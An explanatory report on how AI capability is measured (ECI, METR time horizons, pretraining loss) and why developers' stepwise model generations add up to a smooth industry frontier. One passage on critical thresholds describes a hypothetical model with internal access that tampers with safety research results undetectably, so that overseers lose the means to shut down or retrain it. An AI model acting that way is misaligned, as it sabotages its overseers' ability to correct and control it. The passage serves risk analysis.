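# Model generations, unreleased internal models and the smoothness of AI progress curves

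## Industry trends, model generations and release dates

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind improve their AI models in generations. A generation is a new model, or family of models, that replaces a developer's previous best after a new round of training. The capability of a developer's best model stays roughly the same between generations, then rises by a step when the next one arrives. On charts that combine all developers' models, the frontier, meaning the highest capability any developer has reached by a given date, climbs fairly evenly because many companies release models at different times.

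Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, was a small advance for the industry but a large one for Anthropic. On the general capability scale published by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, it scored less than one point above the best earlier model from any company, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. It scored almost five points above Claude Opus 4.8, the best earlier Anthropic model in Epoch's table.

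If models become dangerous at some level of capability, one company's model will reach that level first, and it may do so abruptly even if progress across the industry is smooth.

### From pretraining to release

Developers make large language models in stages, starting with pretraining. They split a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's weights, its internal numbers, until the model predicts each next token well. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The two are equivalent because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. He thinks most other techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence this process produces.

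Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest assistants, among other things. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training (RL plus fine-tuning on examples) lets it access that knowledge, and the harness, the software around the model, lets it apply the knowledge.

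Testing, internal use and release come next, and they overlap with training more than the word "stages" suggests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, the company saved snapshots of the model at various points in training. Early signs suggested the model would be very capable, so Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review to check that it would not damage internal systems before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on February 24, 2026. Anthropic published the system card six weeks later, on April 7, and even then gave access only to a limited set of partners, for defensive security work. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release.

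A model can improve gradually from snapshot to snapshot, and nothing in this sequence makes its ability jump at any one moment. Progress looks like a step because staff or customers use the old model until the new one is good enough and has passed its tests, and then they get weeks or months of improvement at once. Pretraining makes progress even less smooth because it is one big project with a start date. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that in late November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks. Researchers can use some of the ideas they have during a run in post-training, but a better mix of pretraining data or a new architecture usually has to wait for the next run.

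### The Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's version of it

The usual way to compare models is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. A benchmark stops being useful for comparing strong models once they all score near 100%, and a very hard one isn't useful for comparing weak models because they all score near zero. Two models may also have no benchmark in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses these problems with item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses the pattern of scores to estimate the test-takers' ability and the tests' difficulty together.

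Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistics. Each AI model *m* has a single capability number *C*. Each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which says how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*<sub>b</sub>(*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. Ho and colleagues fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models tested on both benchmarks.

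The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so points are meaningful only by comparison. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty, for example, leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI probably set the scale by fixing the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, since its public table lists them at exactly 130 and 150 points, with no error ranges. Those 20 points separate a model released in June 2024 from one released in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 equals about four months of industry progress.

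A gap of one or two points between models may not reflect a real difference. The table puts the 90% range for Fable 5 at 159.3 to 165.8, which includes the central estimates for GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day, and they differ by three points. The five-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is harder to dismiss, because their ranges barely overlap.

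The bigger weakness is that the method reduces a model's abilities to one number. Ho and colleagues admit that this cannot really capture what a model can do, and chose it for simplicity. In their fit, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. This matters when assessing danger, because a large jump in one skill, such as breaking into computers, could change the overall number only modestly.

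Anthropic computes its own version of the ECI, called the AECI, by applying the same method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic warns against comparing its scores directly with the public ECI because few models and tests link the internal results to the external ones. Hard tests are still scarce even with the extra benchmarks. Most of these are below Mythos Preview's level, so that model's score has a wide error range.

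### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. This length, called the time horizon, is given in human working time, a more familiar unit than ECI points, since an ECI score of 160 does not show what a model can do.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, ranging from picking the right file out of a list (a few seconds) to projects of around 30 hours. They timed skilled people on the tasks in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. They then had AI models attempt the same tasks and fitted an S-shaped curve of success against human time for each model. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, this was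 about 50 minutes, so it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person 50 minutes, regardless of how long the model itself worked. Horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long.

Later models have far exceeded that figure, but the method's limits remain. The tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length. Human completion times also depend on who is timed. On a small set of METR's own coding jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so the same model can have a horizon of an hour or of most of a day depending on whom METR timed. And when a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, few tasks are left for estimating the length at which it would succeed half the time.

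These problems affect comparisons over time less than they affect absolute values. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon, so a change from one hour to two counts as much as a change from ten hours to twenty. Ho and colleagues found that their measure of general capability accounted for about 85% of the variation in this logarithm.

### Pretraining loss

Both of those measures need a model that can at least attempt tasks. Pretraining loss is available earlier, before any reinforcement learning. It measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training, so lower is better.

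Raschka explains the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities assigned to every token in the test text. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative logarithms would be 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss would be 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

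Developers have long used loss internally because it lets them forecast how strong a model will be once pretraining ends, as Kaplan notes. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits loss with outlasting many benchmarks. Outsiders almost never saw the numbers until November 2026. That month, OpenAI published them for 13 models, measured on held-out data from its own codebase, according to Cotra and Denain (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Anthropic followed in December.

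Loss does not capture any of the extensive development that happens after pretraining. The table below shows four OpenAI models, with loss and AECI figures from Faisal's report on Kaplan's post and ECI figures from Epoch AI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

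From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of the other models but scored below o1 and o3. The AECI and ECI agree closely here, though nothing in their construction guarantees it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found a similar pattern in open-weight reasoning models. Among those with equal perplexity, ECI scores still rose over time, about half as fast as at the open-weight reasoning frontier, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to closed models such as OpenAI's.

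Loss also depends on the test text and on how a developer splits it into tokens. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), raised this as one of two obvious problems with the metric, the other being that it covers only pretraining. One can therefore compare the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves, but not their heights. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) also shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity need not be the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on how confident a model is in its answers.

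### Three meanings of "step"

Charts plot a model's score at its release or announcement date, though often nothing changed inside the company on that date. A "step" can mean three events. A step in capability is a rise in what the developer's best model can do, and it builds up during training. A step in availability happens when the developer's staff can start using that model. A step in public view happens when outsiders get the model or learn that it exists.

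Anthropic's models from spring 2026 show how much a company's internal progress can differ from its public release record. Mythos Preview became available inside the company on February 24, and Anthropic judged it significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in its previous risk report. Epoch AI's table has no entry for Mythos Preview. It lists Opus 4.6 in early February and Opus 4.7 in mid-April, one point higher, so anyone who followed only the table would have thought Anthropic was barely progressing. In June the table showed a rise of almost five points within twelve days, from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but the twelve days are the time between two releases and don't show how long the improvement took to build.

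Safeguards on a public release can also hide some of what a model can do. Anthropic released a single model in two configurations, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 is available to the general public and has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5, which it gave to a small number of trusted partners. Tests of Fable 5 in those fields could therefore understate the underlying model's capabilities.

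The public sometimes sees a jump in AI progress without a model release. The charts from Anthropic that Kaplan published on December 4, 2026 included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. Outsiders learned of all three that day, up to four months late. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 pointed out in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world today cannot see what goes on inside AI companies.

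### Critical thresholds and warning zones

A critical threshold is a capability level beyond which nobody could correct a serious failure of the model. People disagree about whether such a threshold exists in practice and where it might lie. The warning zone is the range just below it, where the developer would learn from a failure and could still repair the damage.

In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers the threat that a model with powerful access inside an organization might tamper with the organization's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Suppose a company uses its own model to help with this research, and the model alters the results clumsily. If a researcher notices that the numbers have changed, restores the data, retrains the model and puts tighter checks on the next one, the model was in the warning zone. Now suppose a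 more capable model alters the results in a way that no one at the company can detect, and the company relies on those results to give the model's successors more access and less supervision. If the people in charge find out only after they have lost the means to shut the models down or retrain them, that model was past the critical threshold.

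## How separate steps add up to a smooth industry curve

### The highest of several staircases

On a chart, each developer's best released score traces a staircase, and the public frontier on any date is the highest of these staircases. With *n* developers,

frontier(*t*) = max(*C*<sub>1</sub>(*t*), …, *C*<sub>n</sub>(*t*))

where *C*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) is the score of developer *i*'s best released model at time *t*.

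In the simplest case, *n* developers are equally good, and all their models land on the same trend line, which rises *r* points a month. Each developer releases a model every *T* months, and the developers take turns at even intervals. A new model then beats its developer's previous model by *rT* points, because the line has climbed for *T* months in between. The newest rival model is only *T*/*n* months old, so the frontier rises by *rT*/*n* points.

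Suppose four developers each release a model every eight months, and the scores of new models rise by one point a month, starting from zero in month 0. Developer A releases in months 0, 8 and 16, B in months 2 and 10, C in months 4 and 12, and D in months 6 and 14. In month 14, D replaces a model that scored 6 with one that scores 14. D's staff and customers gain eight points at once, but the frontier rises by only two because C had released a model that scored 12 two months earlier.

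If A is instead eight points ahead, its models score 8, 16 and 24 while its rivals stay on the old line. The rivals never catch A's current model before A replaces it, so only A's new models move the frontier.

| Month | Developer releasing | Its own step | Frontier's step if all are level | Frontier's step if A is 8 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | B | 8 | 2 | 0 |
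| 12 | C | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 14 | D | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 16 | A | 8 | 2 | 8 |

A smaller lead has a partial effect. If A is three points ahead, its releases move the frontier by five points, B's don't move it, C's move it by one, and D's move it by two. In general, a leader that is *L* points ahead moves the frontier by *L* + *rT*/*n*, up to a maximum of its full step *rT*. In this example, a lead of six points is enough to reach the maximum.

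The frontier gains eight points every eight months in all of these cases, so its average rate doesn't show how large its steps are. The size of the steps depends on release timing as well as skill. If four equally skilled developers all released in the same week, the frontier would jump eight points and then stay flat for eight months. Release dates sometimes coincide, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both came out on February 5, 2026.

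### Averages, interim versions and fitted lines

Using many benchmarks also smooths the curve. If a model gains 30 percentage points on one test out of 50 and nothing on the others, its average rises by 0.6 points. The ECI isn't a plain average, but it draws on more than 50 benchmarks and dilutes a narrow jump in much the same way. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's model first scored 166 on the ECI, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. That overall score hid a difference between subjects. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on math benchmarks alone but scored 164 on software engineering, three points below Fable 5.1.

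Interim versions break one large step into several small ones. Anthropic's 7.5-point rise from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to Fable 5 in June reached the public in steps of 1.0, 1.8 and 4.7 points. Google released its Gemini 4 models even closer together. Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, scored one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon on a general index run by an independent testing company, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). (That index and the ECI use different scales, so one cannot compare their points.)

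A straight line drawn through release dates can also make progress look smoother than it was. If A were the only developer in the example, its models would score 0, 8 and 16 in months 0, 8 and 16. A straight line would pass exactly through all three points, even though the frontier moved eight points at a time. A good fit is therefore evidence that the average rate was steady, but it doesn't rule out large steps.

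Epoch AI's trend line since September 2024 fits the real scores well, passing within about 2.2 points of all 13 models that took the lead up to June 2026. GPT-5 Pro is furthest from the line, about two points below it, or eight weeks of progress at the trend rate. But Epoch AI's forecast for the next leading model allows for larger deviations. Its 90% range for early December 2026 is 165 to 175 points, which covers more than eight months of progress.

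### Researchers' effort

Researchers may smooth the curve by working hardest when they are just short of a record. Greenblatt's *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* gives the example of ImageNet, a test in which programs label photographs. The record on ImageNet improved smoothly for years, though only a handful of ideas drove the improvement. One of them was batch normalization, which rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers. Greenblatt writes that removing it from later models would greatly harm them, yet the paper that introduced it cut the record error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%.

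His explanation is that the researchers probably stopped tuning their system once it had beaten the record. Other people then achieved the rest of the gain gradually in later papers. The reverse should happen when a benchmark stalls, because a small improvement is then enough for a record and more people try for one. Greenblatt compares this to a control system, which pushes harder when a reading falls short and eases off when it reaches the target. He allows for exceptions such as residual networks, another advance in image recognition, which seem to have beaten the record by a wide margin because doing so was easy.

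Greenblatt presents the argument as likely rather than proven, and one example can't establish how common the effect is. The argument leads him to warn that smooth benchmark curves may be a poor guide to a period of very high investment, when researchers' incentives could be quite different. For instance, a company that uses its best model to speed up its own research has a reason to keep improving that model long after it has passed every rival.

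Readers of the post disagreed about whether these incentives make a jump less likely. One agreed that they add points to the curve but saw no reason they would prevent a jump, particularly just before AI reaches human-level generality. Another didn't see much difference between the incentives behind ImageNet records and those that will drive later AI, and expected many people to be working on tiny improvements to a fairly mature technology right up to that point. The disagreement turns on whether the important ideas still to come will be small refinements or early breakthroughs, which the same discussion compared to adjustments to a modern airliner and the first flights of more than a few kilometers.

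### Developers' steps in Epoch AI's table

The table below uses Epoch AI's list of models to check the staircase model against real releases. It starts after the release of o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on September 12, 2024, and ends in mid-August 2026. It counts a step each time a developer beat its own previous best score, and a frontier step each time a model beat every earlier model's score.

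| | Steps | Average step | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public frontier | 12 | 2.2 | 6.0 (o1) |
| OpenAI | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 (o1) |
| Anthropic | 10 | 3.2 | 7.5 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Google DeepMind | 8 | 3.7 | 8.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| xAI | 6 | 4.2 | 8.3 (Grok 3) |
| Meta | 4 | 6.5 | 19.5 (Muse Spark) |

Every developer's average step was larger than the frontier's, as the model predicts, but by less than the simple formula suggests. With three equally placed developers, each one's steps should be three times as large as the frontier's. The average step for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together was 3.2 points, only about one and a half times the frontier's.

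Most of the smoothness came from one leading company, OpenAI, releasing often. OpenAI made nine of the twelve frontier steps, Google two and Anthropic one. Every new OpenAI best was also a new industry best, so the industry curve consisted of OpenAI's own steps plus three from its competitors. Those three also helped smooth the curve. OpenAI's best score rose 4.4 points from o1 to o3, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out between them and split the rise into steps of 2.0 and 2.4 points. Gemini 3 Pro likewise split a 4.8-point OpenAI step in late 2025.

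Some of the small steps are also not new generations. The o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro models are versions of o3 and GPT-5 that use more computation on each answer, and each added less than half a point. Without those two, OpenAI's average step is 3.6 points and the frontier's is 2.6. Measurement error affects these averages less than it affects individual steps, because an average step is the total rise divided by the number of steps, so errors in the middle of the series cancel out.

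Meta had the largest step by far. Its best score rose from 133.0 in April 2025, with Llama 4 Maverick, to 152.6 a year later, with Muse Spark. A rise of that size takes nearly 17 months at the industry's trend rate. Muse Spark didn't raise the frontier, because GPT-5.4 Pro had already scored 158.6. A developer that is catching up can therefore take very large steps without changing the industry curve.

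### Long leads and large jumps

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the closest real case to the example with one developer far ahead. In a dataset that Epoch AI extended back to 2021, the frontier stayed flat for a year after OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022, then jumped about seven points when GPT-4 scored 125.8. The error ranges on these early scores are wide, so the exact size of the jump is uncertain.

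GPT-4 then led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it on February 29, 2024. Epoch AI found that 17 models led from then through June 2026. The longest of their leads, o1's, lasted 98 days, and the median was about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. GPT-4's lead would be one of these, because Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points in the table used above.

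The frontier's average rate of improvement has changed too. Epoch AI fitted a line with a single bend to the leading models in the dataset that goes back to 2021. In the best fit, scores rose about 8 points a year before April 8, 2024, and about 15 after. Both the date and the size of the change are uncertain. When Epoch AI refitted the line to resampled data, the 90% range was March 2023 to August 2024 for the bend and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speedup.

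A bent line has no gap, so it cannot represent a sudden jump. For its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, including some that can, by how well they predicted later results on four measures of capability. On three of these measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of math benchmarks), the best choice was two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer, and one for all earlier models. The reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by a slope two to three times as steep.

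The fourth measure, based on the coding test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not emphasized such conditions. The other three measures focus heavily on math and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, so the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work.

More frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is, because less improvement is unreleased at any given time. Epoch AI tested for this by drawing sloping lines between releases instead of flat ones, and its main conclusions held.

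In Epoch AI's later version of the analysis, with data up to September 1, 2026, the older line rises 6 points a year and the line for reasoning models rises 14. At o1-mini's release, the reasoning line is 4.7 points above the older one, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate.

The scores moved more abruptly than that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 130.0 in the summer of 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini raised the frontier to 136.6 in September, and o1 raised it to 142.7 in December, so within six months the industry made progress that would have taken two years at the old rate. Staggered releases from different companies did little to smooth the rise, because OpenAI's rivals had no comparable models to release in between. The rivals made similar jumps afterward. DeepSeek's best score rose 6.6 points with R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic's rose 7.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. A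 trend line that begins with o1-mini leaves out the first of OpenAI's two rises, which makes progress in this period look smoother than it was.

### The November 2026 jump

In October 2026 the leading developers were nearly level. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top spot on the ECI, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Fable 5.1 at 166. Google had not been this close to the frontier since February.

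On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. That was five points above the previous high, GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Of the twelve frontier steps counted above, only o1's was larger. In less than three weeks, a three-way contest had ended with Anthropic well ahead.

Epoch AI's trend line, projected from its September data, gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% range that reaches almost exactly 174. Fable 5.2 landed six points above the line, at the top of that range. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI changed its scoring method between the forecast and the release. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, but Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 by November. Bogaart and her colleagues call the jump notable but warn that it is a single data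 point.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. It scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index but still came second to Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This was a large step for OpenAI, but it did not move the frontier on that index. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the same two models also held the top two places on the ECI.

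### Release intervals through 2026

Developers now release models far more often than they did in 2024. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) collects the dates of 67 flagship releases by seven developers, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The figures below are average days between releases.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven developers | 29 | 14 | 8 |
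| OpenAI | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 116 | 55 | 29 |

Segreto attributes much of the industry-wide change to new companies entering the field, since more developers produce more releases even if none of them speeds up. That explanation fits the years since 2024 less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic also sped up. Between 2024 and 2026, the average gap between releases shrank by a factor of 3.6 across the industry, about 3 at OpenAI and 4 at Anthropic, though Google's gap was longer in the first half of 2026 than in 2025. The count also has at least one omission. Segreto writes that Meta had released no frontier language model since April 2025, but Epoch AI's table lists Muse Spark in April 2026 and an update in July.

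Shorter intervals should mean smaller steps, but faster progress partly offsets the reduction. At the old rate of 6 points a year, an interval of 110 days, typical of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, gives an expected step of 1.8 points. At 14 points a year, an interval of 32 days gives an expected step of 1.2 points. The interval fell by about 70%, but the expected step fell by only about a third.

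Actual steps are larger than 1.2 points because many releases don't beat the developer's own best model. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI beat its own best score in February, March and April 2026, at gaps of 56, 28 and 49 days, but not again before the data ended in mid-August. GPT-5.6 Sol, its main release in July, scored slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's gaps between new bests shrank from 73 days to 70, 42 and then 12 days, with Fable 5. Later Fable releases came further apart. Artificial Analysis (2026) was covering Fable 5.1 by September 1, about twelve weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 followed ten weeks later.

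Segreto doubts that the intervals can keep halving. Part of the latest reduction came because developers stopped saving improvements for one annual flagship, a change they can make only once. He argues that to go much faster, they would need something new, such as quicker training runs or research that AI systems do themselves.

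## What sets the size of one developer's step

A longer wait between releases usually means a larger step, but the size also depends on what the developer changed in training. A developer can use more computation, find better methods and data, or do more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1, for example, added six points to the company's best score about three months after o1-mini, which was a normal interval for OpenAI in 2024.

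### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The raw count understates progress because better methods get more out of each operation. Effective compute corrects for this:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

An efficiency gain of 2 means the new methods reach the same result with half as many operations as the old ones. Such gains come from the network's design, the training procedure and the data. Some of this work is dull. Raschka's example is figuring out how much code to put in the training mix.

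Capability scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which lets one split a step into two parts:

step ≈ *b* × (log<sub>10</sub> of the increase in compute + log<sub>10</sub> of the efficiency gain)

Here *b* is the number of points that a tenfold increase is worth.

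Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Suppose a developer trains a new model nine months after its last one, with ten times as much compute. At that rate, efficiency improves by a factor of 6<sup>0.75</sup>, or about 3.8, in nine months. Effective compute therefore grows about 38 times, which is 1.6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The extra compute contributes 1.0 of these and the better methods 0.6.

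The value of *b* is less certain, but we can estimate it roughly from published figures. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more training compute and spending on data. A sixfold annual gain from better algorithms is 0.78 orders of magnitude. If that is 60% to 80% of the total, effective compute grows by 1.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude a year. Dividing Epoch AI's trend of 14 ECI points a year by that growth rate gives 11 to 14 points per order of magnitude.

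| Increase in training compute | Months since last model | Increase in effective compute | Orders of magnitude | Rough step in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.6 times | 0.2 | 2–3 |
| None | 9 | 3.8 times | 0.6 | 6–8 |
| 3 times | 9 | 12 times | 1.1 | 11–15 |
| 10 times | 9 | 38 times | 1.6 | 17–23 |
| None | 24 | 36 times | 1.6 | 17–22 |

Actual steps have been much smaller than the tenfold case. Since late 2024, the average step at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has been 3.2 points, which corresponds to slightly less than a doubling of effective compute. The largest, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.4 points, corresponds to a four- to sixfold increase. Interim versions explain part of the difference, because a developer that spreads 17 to 23 points over four releases gains only four to six points with each.

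These conversions are crude because the sixfold rate is an industry average, and a single developer can progress faster or slower than that for a year or more. The rate also reflects how capable finished models were, so it combines improvements from pretraining and from everything that comes afterward.

Compute and efficiency aren't fully separate either, because some methods help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The design might make a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations 1.1 times as efficient and one of 10<sup>25</sup> four times as efficient. If the advantage grew evenly between those sizes, a tenfold larger run would have about 13 times the effective compute.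 A developer that scales up after a long pause could therefore gain extra efficiency from methods it already had. Davidson guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and over such short periods this effect distorts their measurements very little.

### Anthropic's training runs

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and in many cases considerably fewer. Running at 40% of peak speed, 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a little over three months. Outsiders, however, have usually assumed that the most capable models needed the most compute.

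Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same disclosure that day. He said that outsiders generally overestimate the company's compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports his clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

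The word "most" allows for exceptions, which may be the models that matter here. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations without contradicting the statement. He thinks it does imply that some Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8, used fewer. If he is right, Anthropic's biggest steps may still have come partly from bigger training runs. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's loss figures plotted against training compute instead of release dates. This would let outsiders separate the two parts of a step, but companies keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons.

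Compute also affects the size of a step indirectly. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since researchers need it to run experiments and generate synthetic training data. A training run's operation count leaves out the experiments that made the run efficient, so a company with plenty of chips can take a large step without a large final run. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> operations in any one run. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use that number to define the frontier models they regulate, so a model could take the lead without meeting either law's definition.

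### Gains after pretraining

Three Anthropic models show how far a developer can get without lowering pretraining loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, according to 机器之心's figures from Kaplan's charts. Anthropic's score on its own capability index still rose by 10.5 points in the eight months from the first to the last. Equal loss doesn't prove that the three share one pretrained model, but better text prediction can't explain the gain.

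Loss doesn't reflect these gains because developers measure it by having the model assign probabilities to the next token immediately, with no space to work anything out. RL improves a model partly by teaching it to reason in writing first. Pachocki says this kind of reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

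A bigger investment in pretraining can produce a weaker model. GPT-4.5 was larger than earlier OpenAI models and predicted text better than o3, but scored 12 AECI points lower.

The table gives 机器之心's figures for seven released Anthropic models, in order of release. (Kaplan's charts also include unreleased ones.)

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
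| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had the same loss as Fable 5. Both had much lower loss than the Sonnet models, so pretraining had clearly improved by then. But the capability gain that came with a given drop in loss kept changing. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the AECI rose 4.7 points while loss fell by only 0.002. From Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, loss fell three times as much, but the AECI rose only 2.0 points. Both comparisons are rough because of rounding and measurement error, and Opus and Fable are different model families. Even so, using the first comparison to forecast the AECI gain in the second would have given a figure that was far too high.

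The measured size of a step also depends on the index. Fable 5.2 was only two points above Opus 5.5 on the AECI, but it beat every earlier model by at least five points on the public ECI. The two indexes draw on different benchmarks, and Anthropic tests its own models in their best internal configuration. A step can therefore look exceptional to outsiders but ordinary to the company that made it, or the reverse.

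Gains from RL may also come in a burst, because RL compute can grow much faster than total compute for a while. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for RL can do fifty times as much RL without adding chips by raising that share to 50%, though this cuts pretraining compute by about half. After that, RL compute can't grow faster than total compute for long.

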